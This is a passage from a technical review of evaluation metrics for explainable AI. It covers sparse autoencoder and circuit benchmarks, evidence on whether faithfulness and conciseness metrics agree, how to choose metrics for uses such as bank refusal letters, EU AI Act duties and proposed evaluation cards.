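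This is simulatability applied to a neuron. VXAI counts such descriptions as natural-language explanations, but the metric resembles one it reserves for surrogates, because the description and GPT-4 together imitate the neuron. The score measures how well the description predicts when the neuron is active, but not how the neuron affects the model's output. A neuron that responds to mentions of money could therefore have a perfect description and no influence on any answer.

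Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), evaluates these networks in eight ways. The main metrics include:

| Metric | What it measures | Nearest VXAI quality |
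|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features are active at once | Conciseness |
| Loss recovered | How well the model works with the rewritten activations | Faithfulness |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's description to recognise text that activates it | Faithfulness of the description |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept | Plausibility |
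| Feature absorption | How often a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one replaces it | None |
| Disentanglement | Whether changing one fact, such as a city's country, leaves others unchanged | None |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes selected knowledge | None |

Loss recovered compares the model's prediction error with the rewritten activations to its error when the evaluator sets those activations to zero:

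loss recovered = (error with zeros − error with rewriting) / (error with zeros − original error)

If these errors are 9, 3.2 and 3, the score is (9 − 3.2) / (9 − 3), or 97%. Karvonen and colleagues found that better scores on the usual measures, sparsity and loss recovered, did not reliably improve results on the more practical tests.

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections inside a model that carries out a particular task. To test one, an evaluator keeps the circuit running normally but gives everything outside it the activations from a different input. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller and colleagues (2025) calculate

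circuit faithfulness = (score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of full model − score of empty circuit)

Here the score is how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. If it is 4 for the full model, 0 for an empty circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, faithfulness is 75%. The benchmark repeats this calculation for circuits of different sizes, much as deletion tests remove more and more of an image. It then summarises the results with two measures. One rewards higher values, so a circuit at 125% does better than one at 100%, which suits finding components that help with a task. The other rewards closeness to 100%, so 75% and 125% are penalised equally, which suits finding components that reproduce the model's behaviour.

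A separate part of the benchmark tests whether researchers have found where a model stores a particular quantity. They replace the activations at the supposed location with those from another input and check whether the output changes as predicted. On this test, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

VXAI does not assign a consistent level to tests that replace a model's activations but leave the original input and the model's weights unchanged. It places a test that substitutes reconstructed activations at Level II, one that alters activations representing concepts at Level III, and one that inserts random activations at Level IV. A consistent rule would help more for language models than for images, because replacing activations is the standard way to test claims about a language model's internal parts.

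### Is a sixth type needed?

Descriptions of neurons are natural-language explanations, and sparse features fit the definition of concepts. Circuits are harder to place. A circuit marks parts of the model, so it doesn't fit VXAI's feature attributions, which score parts of the input. It also isn't a white-box surrogate, because a network with thousands of remaining connections may still be unreadable.

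Dembinsky and colleagues allow for new explanation types, so one could be added for circuits. Extending feature attribution to internal components would be simpler, because a circuit is essentially a list of the components that matter, and the main metrics for evaluating circuits are versions of deletion and insertion.

Adding a sixth type would not remove the more serious confusion about what is being explained. A sentence that explains a model's answer, a neuron's activity or a table of SHAP values belongs to the same type in each case. Recording what is being explained next to each metric would make clear that a 90% reduction in unfaithful narratives and a simulatability score of 0.46 measure different things.

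## Do metrics for the same quality agree?

VXAI's classification does not show whether metrics in the same class give similar results. If they don't, which explanation method scores best depends partly on the metric used. Most of the evidence on whether metrics agree concerns faithfulness.

### Early warnings

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed three checks from psychological testing, where researchers also must judge a measure without knowing the true value of what it measures.

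| Check | Question | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Between images | Does a metric rank the explanation methods in the same order for every image? | Krippendorff's α |
| Between methods | Do different methods get their high and low scores on the same images? | Rank correlation |
| Between metrics | Do two metrics give similar scores to one method's heatmaps? | Rank correlation |

Krippendorff's α is

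α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random.

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. They then used two metrics to score heatmaps from four explanation methods and an edge detector. The area over the perturbation curve replaces more and more pixels, while Faithfulness Estimate replaces one at a time. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

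The scores depended heavily on such details, and the metrics could be unreliable for individual heatmaps. Tomsett and colleagues also concluded that the metrics did not measure the same kind of faithfulness. Redundant features make this less surprising. Neighbouring pixels often carry the same information, so a metric that replaces them one at a time can give a very different result from one that replaces them together.

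*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopts the first two checks and treats an identical ranking for every image as the ideal when choosing a method. This ideal is too strict if one method really is better than another for some images and worse for others. A low α matters most to someone explaining a single image, such as a doctor with one scan, because a ranking averaged over thousands of images may not hold for that one.

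### Testing a metric without a known answer

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* compares three explanation methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. One of them, plain gradients, ranks first on one faithfulness metric and last on another.

The paper argues that nobody can check whether such a metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it should, because this would require a correct explanation for comparison. Its framework, MetaQuantus, instead checks whether the metric is reliable. A reliable metric's scores should stay almost the same after minor changes to the input or model, which barely affect the prediction, but should change after disruptive ones. Hedström and colleagues later applied this criterion to the revised randomisation tests.

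A metric that always returned 0.5 would fail the test because its scores never change, but a metric that measures the wrong quality could still pass. Suppose heatmaps become much more scattered when an evaluator randomises the model, but hardly change when the evaluator adds a little noise. Their entropy would then change in the way the test requires, although entropy measures conciseness, not faithfulness.

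A metric's validity can be checked on small models. For f = 3a + 2b, the correct attribution is (3, 2, 0), and infidelity ranks it first while entropy does not. Such results are hard to apply to large networks. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create images with known correct heatmaps, but this restricted them to very simple models, and the results were not a good guide to more complex ones.

### Agreement between rankings of methods

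LATEC, a benchmark that Klein and colleagues published in 2024, uses 20 metrics. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) cite LATEC and Tomsett and colleagues' study as evidence of widespread disagreement among metrics. To measure agreement themselves, they applied 13 explanation methods to eight datasets and four models that process documents such as forms, receipts and scientific articles. They then scored the results on 17 metrics and calculated how closely the metrics' rankings correlated.

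| Metrics compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Entropy, Gini index and share of features above a threshold | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Effective complexity with those three | Very weak or none |
| Area over the perturbation curve, area between the two deletion curves, insertion, Faithfulness Estimate and faithfulness correlation | Strong |
| Sensitivity-n with other faithfulness metrics | About 0.5 to 0.65 |
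| Monotonicity correlation with Faithfulness Estimate | Weak |
| Infidelity or monotonicity with other faithfulness metrics | None |

The three conciseness metrics in the first row agree only moderately, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.66. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, two of these metrics would rank a random pair of results in the same order about 69% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

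Unlike these three metrics, *effective complexity* uses the model. The evaluator removes features from least to most important until the output changes appreciably, then counts the features that had to stay. In the running example, a change of about 1.6 would meet Saifullah and colleagues' threshold. Attribution A therefore needs two features and B needs all three. C needs two or three, depending on whether the evaluator removes *c* or *b* first. C is the most concise by entropy, but it can at best tie with A on effective complexity because it wrongly marks *b* as unimportant. Effective complexity therefore partly measures faithfulness. VXAI's definitions place it at Level III and the other three at Level I, so the level of contextuality correctly separates metrics that share a name but measure different things.

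The strong agreement among five faithfulness metrics is limited evidence, because three of them use overlapping sets of altered inputs. The area between the curves is calculated from two deletion curves, one of which also gives the area over the perturbation curve. Insertion uses the same altered inputs as the other deletion curve, in reverse order. These three metrics would tend to agree even if the altered inputs distorted all three scores. Their agreement with Faithfulness Estimate and faithfulness correlation is better evidence, since those metrics remove features one at a time or in random sets. But all five used the same replacement values, so they could still share an error.

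Two metrics with similar designs can also disagree. *Monotonicity correlation* and Faithfulness Estimate both compare each feature's attribution with the effect of removing it, but monotonicity correlation ignores signs. For example, the attribution (3, −2, 0) for f wrongly shows *b* as lowering the output, yet its monotonicity correlation is 1, the maximum, while its Faithfulness Estimate is 0.43.

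### Why two metrics matched nothing

*Monotonicity* starts from the baseline and restores features from least to most important. It scores 1 if the output rises at every step and 0 otherwise. In the document tests it was nearly always 0, because a single small dip makes the score 0. With so little variation in its scores, it could not correlate well with other metrics, even those designed to measure the same quality.

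Infidelity also gave most methods nearly identical scores, but here the settings may be responsible. Sensitivity-n, a special case of infidelity, did correlate with the other metrics. To calculate sensitivity-n, Saifullah and colleagues removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the words and image patches. For infidelity, they used a noisy baseline, applying noise at a scale of 0.1 to the raw inputs.

In the running example, removing one feature at a time gave A, B and C infidelities of 0, 4.67 and 2.67. With a baseline of zero plus random noise of standard deviation 0.1, they would be 0, 0.14 and 0.08. The order is the same, but the differences are about 33 times smaller. In a large network, other sources of error could easily hide differences that small. Saifullah and colleagues call infidelity unreliable in their setting, but a footnote specifies that they mean the noisy-baseline version, so their results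 are not evidence against every version of infidelity.

### Tabular data

Pereira and colleagues did not calculate correlations between metrics, but their tables allow a comparison. They used two faithfulness metrics, Faithfulness Estimate and *selectivity*, a deletion test. Their explanation methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation, which replaces each feature in turn and reports the change in output.

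Faithfulness Estimate gave Feature Ablation nearly perfect scores in many cases. Pereira and colleagues point out that the metric and the method work in much the same way, so this result is partly circular. Selectivity also ranked Feature Ablation first in 14 of the 20 groups of results, but by small margins.

The two metrics mostly disagreed about the other methods. Faithfulness Estimate favoured Kernel SHAP over LIME in 19 groups, selectivity favoured LIME in 14, and the metrics ranked the two methods in opposite orders in 13. But the gaps in selectivity were at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those in Faithfulness Estimate were often more than 0.3. Selectivity therefore seems to hardly distinguish the methods that Faithfulness Estimate separates, rather than strongly contradict its ranking.

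The two robustness metrics also disagreed. LIME always had the best maximum sensitivity, but Feature Ablation had the best average sensitivity in 10 of the 20 groups. Both results could be correct, since typical and worst-case stability can differ. However, the inconsistencies noted earlier in these figures are a reason for caution.

Metrics can also appear to agree only because the datasets being compared have different numbers of features. Entropy had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features, so any other metric that rose with the number of features would tend to correlate with entropy across datasets, even if it measured a different quality.

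### Agreement about methods and about single explanations

Schiller and colleagues used two metrics for conveyance, the property they introduced for explanations of a model's uncertainty. *Relative rank improvement* makes one feature unusual and checks whether it moves up the explanation's ranking. A move from fourth place to first scores (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. *Uncertainty conveyance similarity* compares the explanation with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty inside the model should affect each feature's attribution.

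The two metrics were almost unrelated for explanations from the same method. Their correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.09 on the wine-quality data and were also close to zero on handwritten digits. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture distinct aspects of conveyance and complement each other. But the correlations would also be near zero if one of the metrics were mostly noise.

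Their average scores for the wine data suggest more agreement. The table uses one of their two methods of estimating uncertainty, and higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Relative rank improvement | Conveyance similarity (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.719 | 0.916 |
| Gradient × input | 0.719 | 0.711 |
| LRP | 0.715 | 0.873 |
| SHAP | −0.498 | 0.626 |
| LIME | −2.012 | 0.682 |

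Both metrics place SHAP and LIME below the other three methods, and the rank correlation between the columns is about 0.72. Five methods are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast shows that two metrics can rank methods similarly and still disagree about which of a single method's explanations are better.

This distinction helps explain why the studies' findings differ. Saifullah and colleagues compared rankings of methods, some of which were consistently poor, and found considerable agreement between metrics. Tomsett and colleagues checked whether metrics agreed on explanations from a single method, where differences in quality are likely to be smaller. Schiller and colleagues used the same check. A developer choosing a method needs metrics that agree on how methods rank, while somebody deciding whether to trust one explanation needs metrics that agree on individual explanations.

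Reliability also varied with the data. Schiller and colleagues' deletion test ranked the uncertainty explanation methods fairly consistently from one wine to another, with an average correlation of 0.845, but the average was only 0.261 on the digits. For relative rank improvement, the correlation fell from 0.618 on the wine data to 0.025 on the digits, where its rankings of the methods had almost no consistency. Noise is therefore a likely reason for that metric's lack of agreement on the digits, but a less convincing one for the wine data.

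### A faithfulness metric as three choices

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that some faithfulness metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders even without measurement error.

They call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for at least one model and input, the metrics rank two explanations for the same output in opposite orders of faithfulness.

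Their example is a model with four features, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The features also interact, so pairs of them give these outputs:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 |
| *b* and *c* | 7 |
| *c* and *d* | 6 |
| *a* and *d* | 5 |

Infidelity here removes one feature at a time. Sufficiency keeps only an explanation's two highest-ranked features, while comprehensiveness removes them.

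| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | *a*, *b* | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | *b*, *c* | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | *c*, *d* | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on a different metric. The one in the top row gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but it is the worst of the three on the other two metrics. Keeping *a* and *b* leaves an output of only 1, because *a* has little effect without *c* or *d*. No attribution could be best on all three metrics for this model, since only (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of zero.

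If the features did not interact, the exact attribution would score best on all three metrics, but the metrics could still rank imperfect attributions differently. For f = 3a + 2b, infidelity would rate (2, 2.1, 0) above (100, 1, 0). A comprehensiveness test that removed only the top feature would rate (100, 1, 0) higher, because that attribution correctly ranks *a* first.

To show where such differences come from, Shanklin and colleagues write a faithfulness metric as

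faithfulness(e) = 𝒜 [ℓ(x, x′, e)], with each x′ drawn from ν

Here *e* is the explanation, *x* the input and x′ an altered input. The formula contains three choices:

- **Comparisons (ν):** which altered inputs to compare with the original.
- **Assessment (ℓ):** which change in the model's output counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation (𝒜):** how to combine the assessments into one score.

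They also set conditions to keep the choices separate. The evaluator must select the altered inputs without running the model on them first, and the assessment may use the model only through its outputs for *x* and x′. A better result on one comparison must never lower the total, though this doesn't apply to correlations, which combine pairs of numbers. The explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment. The rewritten metric must rank every pair of explanations as the original does.

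Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | Squared error of the predicted change, made negative | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Fall in output, paired with the sum of attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Fall in output | One comparison |
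| Area over the perturbation curve | Growing sets of top features altered | Fall in output | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to top features | Size of the change in output | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Fall in output, made negative | One comparison |
| Insertion | Growing sets of top features restored | Output | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | Size of the change, made negative | Mean |

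Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether attributions *correspond* to changes in output. The next three metrics test whether the output *depends* on the features the explanation selects. The last three test whether those features are *sufficient* to preserve the output. VXAI divides tests into guided and unguided, which separates the correspondence metrics from the others, but its guided group contains both deletion and insertion, so it mixes dependence with sufficiency.

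Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement, that an explanation be accurate about the model, with details left open. For example, "income and debts were important" could mean that the decision would change without them or that they were enough to produce it. People have to decide which meaning they intend before they can test the claim.

They illustrate this with the letters in which US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise a model's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use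 would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. Shapley values are suitable for dividing responsibility, but in this case they are a poor guide to what the applicant should fix or check for errors.

### Three readings of the disagreement

Metrics for the same quality might disagree because some are invalid, because they measure different things, or because evaluators used different settings. Each cause would call for a different change to a classification such as VXAI.

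| Reading | What a classification should do | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Some metrics are invalid | Mark or remove them | They fail on models with known workings under every reasonable setting |
| Faithfulness is several qualities, or one with several meanings | Divide the class by what each metric tests | Reliable metrics still disagree about exact explanations |
| The settings differ | Record the settings with the metric's name | Disagreement disappears when evaluators use the same settings |

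There is some evidence for all three. Monotonicity was useless for the document models, though it may be useful elsewhere. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who judged some faithfulness metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also describe a test by Chan and colleagues (2022) that counts how often a metric ranks a faithful explanation above a random one. A metric that often fails this test is flawed whatever purpose it is used for.

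Differences in settings probably explain much of the disagreement between infidelity and Sensitivity-n. A direct test would be to recalculate infidelity on the same documents by removing words and patches, then check whether it agrees with the other metrics. But settings do not always matter. For both Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation, the rankings were very similar whether Saifullah and colleagues removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features.

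The metrics in the four-feature example disagree even though they share a baseline and the evaluator knows every output, so noise and settings cannot explain all disagreement. But a single reversal is enough to make two metrics rank-non-equivalent, so rank-non-equivalence does not show how often reversals happen. Comprehensiveness-style deletion and insertion test different things, yet they agreed strongly when Saifullah and colleagues used them to compare methods. Dividing a class of metrics is most useful where the difference between them changes actual rankings.

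Shanklin and colleagues' case for a single, incomplete requirement is also weaker for faithfulness as a whole. All eight of their metrics judge explanations by the model's outputs for altered inputs. Their conditions exclude metrics that work differently, and they acknowledge that tests such as remove-and-retrain do not fit. Several of VXAI's 18 groups of faithfulness metrics alter the model or examine its internals. An explanation could be accurate about how the output responds to the input but wrong about the computation inside the model, so it is more natural to say that these metrics measure different qualities.

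To separate noise from a real difference in meaning, evaluators can use a standard correction from psychological testing:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

A metric's reliability is the correlation between its scores when the evaluator repeats the measurement, for example with new random changes. If two metrics had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.3 between them would correspond to about 0.55 without the noise. A correlation close to zero stays close to zero after correcting for noise, unless at least one metric is extremely unreliable. If both reliabilities were 0.5, for example, an observed correlation of 0.03 would rise only to 0.06.

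Metrics for one quality should correlate more with each other than with metrics for other qualities, but Saifullah and colleagues report correlations only among the faithfulness metrics and among the conciseness metrics. Occlusion, Feature Ablation and raw attention scores were among the four methods with the best average ranks for both qualities. These methods may be both faithful and concise, or their faithfulness scores may be high partly because their explanations are concise. Calculating correlations between the two sets of metrics for explanations of known faithfulness would help to show which.

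## How should metrics be chosen for a particular use?

Metrics for the same quality can rank explanation methods differently, so an evaluator has to decide which ones suit the purpose. Dembinsky and colleagues offer a short procedure, though they regard full guidelines as an open research problem:

1. Identify the type of explanation, which rules out the metrics that don't apply to it.
2. Pick the qualities that matter most. If in doubt, faithfulness is the most critical for trust, while conciseness is often the most practical concern for readers.
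3. Work out which levels of contextuality are within reach.
4. Read the descriptions of the remaining metrics and use several that work differently, with more than one reasonable setting.
5. Compare the scores with those of a naive or random explanation.

### A bank and a researcher

Suppose a bank must tell applicants why its model refused them. The model is already in use, so the bank can run it but not retrain it. Meanwhile, a researcher wants to compare new attribution methods, and can choose the models and the data. The procedure might lead them to these metrics:

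| Step | Bank | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation type | Counterfactuals | Feature attributions |
| Main qualities | Faithfulness, plausibility, conciseness | Faithfulness, continuity, efficiency |
| Levels within reach | I to III | I to V |
| Metrics | Validity, number of features changed, actionability, closeness to real data | Infidelity, deletion and insertion, parameter randomisation, models with known weights, maximum sensitivity, running time |
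| Baseline | A random change to one feature | Random attributions |

The two lists have no metrics in common, but the baseline matters in both cases. For the rejected applicant (1, 0, 1), raising a single feature by 0.5 would lead to approval for two of the three features, so advice to raise a randomly chosen feature by that amount has a validity of 67%. The four suggestions examined earlier are hardly better, with a validity of 75%.

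The procedure starts after the explanation type has been chosen, which may be the harder choice for the bank. Metrics offer little help with that choice, because a counterfactual's validity and an attribution's infidelity are not on a common scale. The classification is also better at excluding unsuitable metrics than at choosing among suitable ones. For example, a researcher looking for Level III faithfulness metrics for attributions will still find two main groups, which draw on 85 papers.

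### What people need explanations for

Contextuality describes the access a metric requires, not the context in which people use an explanation. A developer fixing a model and an auditor checking it for discrimination might have the same access but need explanations with different qualities.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people which qualities matter for which uses. They surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI, mostly researchers, and 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis. The crowd workers all considered an investment assistant, after completing a training task on the terms. Participants rated how important 12 criteria were for each use, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for four of the criteria.

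| Use | Faithfulness | Stability | Completeness | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model (experts only) | 4.61 | 4.27 | 3.67 | 3.94 |
| Assessing what the model can do | 4.10 | 4.06 | 3.45 | 4.24 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 3.88 | 3.34 | 4.07 |
| Adjusting how it behaves | 4.31 | 4.09 | 3.76 | 3.72 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.04 | 4.19 |
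| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 3.97 | 4.28 | 3.60 |

Completeness was rated almost a full point more important for auditing than for decisions, a much larger difference than for faithfulness. This is a reason to report completeness and faithfulness separately, although VXAI merges them.

Two of the three criteria with the highest overall ratings, disclosing the explanation's own limitations (4.27) and communicating the model's uncertainty (4.20), are not among VXAI's seven qualities. Compactness ranked eleventh of the 12 criteria, at 3.22, while comprehensibility scored 3.96. People apparently want explanations that are easy to understand but don't equate this with brevity.

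Experts and crowd workers mostly agreed, but crowd workers cared more than experts about explanations tailored to them (3.88 against 3.14). The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between types of application, but with about seven experts per application, the survey could have detected only large differences. Liao and colleagues also warn that the ratings, which are opinions about imagined situations, may not match how people behave.

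### Judging an explanation by the decision it serves

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that an explanation is valuable only insofar as it improves decisions. An evaluator first has to specify a decision problem: the possible actions, the unknown facts that determine their success, the probabilities of those facts and a score for each outcome. The evaluator can then calculate three values.

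Suppose half of a bank's applicants would repay a loan, and a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0. An ideal decision-maker who knew only the repayment rate would average 0.5. The same decision-maker might average, say, 0.8 with the full applications and 0.7 with only the loan officers' own decisions.

| Value | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Ideal score with the applications − ideal score without information | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
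| Human-complementary | Ideal score with the applications − ideal score from the officers' decisions | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 |
| Behavioural | Officers' real score with explanations − their score without | 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04 |

If either of the first two values is close to zero, explanations can add little, so the task is a poor one for testing them. Measuring the behavioural value requires an experiment with people.

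None of these calculations gives the ideal decision-maker an explanation, because one would not help. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the input and the prediction cannot add information beyond what they contain. It can help people only because they do not already make full use of that information.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, similar examples by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted random words by 7. In the other, people judged whether reviews were positive, and the effect of explanations ranged from a 2-point drop in accuracy to a 1-point gain. The researchers calculated that most of the explanations in this second experiment contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected, so the poor result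 was predictable.

They also tested whether explanations listing a model's internal features, found by a sparse autoencoder, help auditors tell if its training data included toxic comments. An ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from seeing more than three features, but the auditors' accuracy kept rising up to five, where the gain was 4 points. A language model stood in for the human auditors, so this is weak evidence about people.

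In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman asks developers of new methods to name a task their method improves and to say how they expect people to use it. One reader replied that a radiologist responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably want to review the AI's reasons even if this doesn't improve accuracy. Another pointed out that an explanation might reveal something the score doesn't measure, such as that the AI advises a student against physics because the department mistreats women. Hullman agreed that a full account should cover cases where the decision problem is wrongly specified.

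### In defence of general-purpose metrics

Defenders of general-purpose metrics can cite the random heatmaps, which improved decisions almost as much as the real ones. An evaluator who looked only at decisions would therefore learn little about whether a heatmap was true to the model, which a faithfulness metric is designed to measure. The danger is greatest when an explanation works well on people but is wrong, a combination Sokol and Vogt call harmful, whereas a correct explanation that nobody can use only wastes effort.

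The proof does not apply when the unknown fact is how the model works. The earlier models f and g, for example, give the same output at (1, 1, 1), but their faithful attributions differ, so an auditor can use them to tell which model a bank is using. Faithfulness can therefore be directly relevant to an auditor's decision.

Computed metrics also have a practical advantage, because an evaluator can rerun them on each new model with little effort. The inventor of a method cannot anticipate every decision people will use it to make, and an experiment on one task may not predict results on another.

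Sokol and Vogt propose evaluating an explanation system in parts: the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the form in which a person sees it, and the exchange through which the person receives it. They recommend testing the algorithm mainly by computation and the other two parts with users, then testing all three together. They compare this to software engineering, where developers test each component, then groups of components, then the whole program, and finally whether it meets users' needs. The algorithm itself may also have parts. LIME, for example, has separate steps for representing the input, sampling altered versions and generating the explanation.

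This helps to locate faults. If applicants misunderstand the bank's letters, testing only the finished letters would not show whether the algorithm found the wrong reasons or the letters explained the right ones badly. Sokol and Vogt go further, suggesting that a new counterfactual method needs only algorithmic tests because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. That seems premature, since computed scores barely predicted how people rated individual counterfactuals in the study by Liedeker and colleagues described earlier.

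### What the EU AI Act requires

Sometimes the law determines what an explanation is for. The European Union's AI Act classes certain systems, including those used for credit scoring, as high-risk. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) identify three sets of duties under the Act and interpret them as requirements for faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

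| Duty | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision to the person affected (Article 86) | Cite only real influences and leave none out | Stable, and partly resistant to manipulation | Few features |
| Give instructions for use and allow human oversight (Articles 13–14) | Leave no influence out, be reasonably complete and preferably cite only real influences | Stable and resistant to manipulation | No requirement |
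| Write technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Cite only real influences, leave none out and be complete | Stable and resistant to manipulation | Detailed |

Different uses call for different levels of complexity, so a conciseness score that suits a refusal letter would count against technical documentation. As Sovrano and colleagues describe them, none of these duties requires a particular metric or minimum score.

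They then rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They divided the ratings by five and averaged them within each category, giving mandatory properties a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partial ones 0.5. The final score is the plain average of the scores for the required categories. They excluded methods of the wrong kind, such as those that explain only single decisions when the law requires a description of the whole model.

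SHAP came first for all three sets of duties, with 0.80 for Article 86. Second for that article was Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules:

(0.70 for faithfulness + 0.33 for robustness + 1.00 for complexity) / 3 = 0.68

Yet Anchors had the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory. Its brevity made up for this in the average, but a bank using it might give nearly identical applicants different reasons. SHAP's perfect faithfulness rating is also open to question for refusal letters, since Shanklin and colleagues showed that Shapley values can leave out the factors most worth correcting. The scores are best read as structured expert opinion rather than measurements, and Sovrano and colleagues say they do not prove compliance.

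Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 11, 13 and 14. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a page by the law firm Cuatrecasas, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

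It is less clear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, starts to apply. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is not in that chapter. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general application date. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

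### Toolkits and evaluation cards

The available software also influences which metrics people choose. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in Quantus and 11, for faithfulness and stability, in the 2022 work of Agarwal and colleagues, who developed the toolkit OpenXAI. Both collections cover only feature attributions, so they would suit the researcher but not the bank with its counterfactuals. A shared toolkit makes results easier to reproduce, but its default settings can become standard even if nobody has justified them for a particular use.

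Better documentation would help evaluators judge whether a metric suits their case. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found five recurring faults. Papers introduce metrics without saying which qualities they target, omit the conditions under which results are valid, seldom test a metric's sensitivity or stability, rarely acknowledge when it disagrees with other metrics, and often provide no code. They propose that every new metric come with an "evaluation card", and fill one in for the area under the deletion curve.

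| Part of the card | What it records | Deletion example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, target qualities, whether the test involves people | Faithfulness, without people |
| Scope and context | Models, data and assumptions | Attributions for images and text; assumes the replacement values are meaningful |
| Implementation and validation | Code, evidence, ways to game the metric, known failures | Public code; sensitive to the replacement; misleading when features are correlated |
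| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics, which to prefer in a conflict, when to avoid the metric | Preferable to insertion for finding features the model needs; unsuitable on its own |

The completed card treats a high area under the deletion curve as good, although lower is better. The template has no field for whether higher or lower scores are better, and adding one would make this mistake easier to spot.

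The card also accompanies the paper that introduces a metric, but later users make important choices too, such as the replacement value in a deletion test, and need to report them. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops and adding the card to the checklists that conferences already use.

### Merging scores into one number

An evaluator with several scores may want a single ranking. Dembinsky and colleagues describe proposals that put the scores on a common scale, for example by comparing them with the scores of random or perfect explanations, and then combine them with a weighted sum or a harmonic mean. They find no consensus on how to do this.

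A weighted sum lets one quality compensate for another. A method that gives the same explanation for every input might score 0 for faithfulness and 1 for conciseness, continuity and consistency. Its average of 0.75 would rank it above a method that scored 0.7 on all four. The harmonic mean avoids this because it falls to zero when any one score does, but it would also give zero to a method that scored zero only on conciseness.

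A weighted average can favor the wrong method even when its weights reflect the use. Liao and colleagues suggest deriving the weights from their importance ratings, which for auditing are 4.66 for faithfulness and 2.84 for compactness. Suppose one method scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.2 for compactness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted averages are 0.63 and 0.68, so the less faithful method wins, even though faithfulness is the clear priority for auditing. It is better to set a minimum for each essential quality, discard the methods that fall short and compare the rest on each quality separately.

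### How good is good enough?

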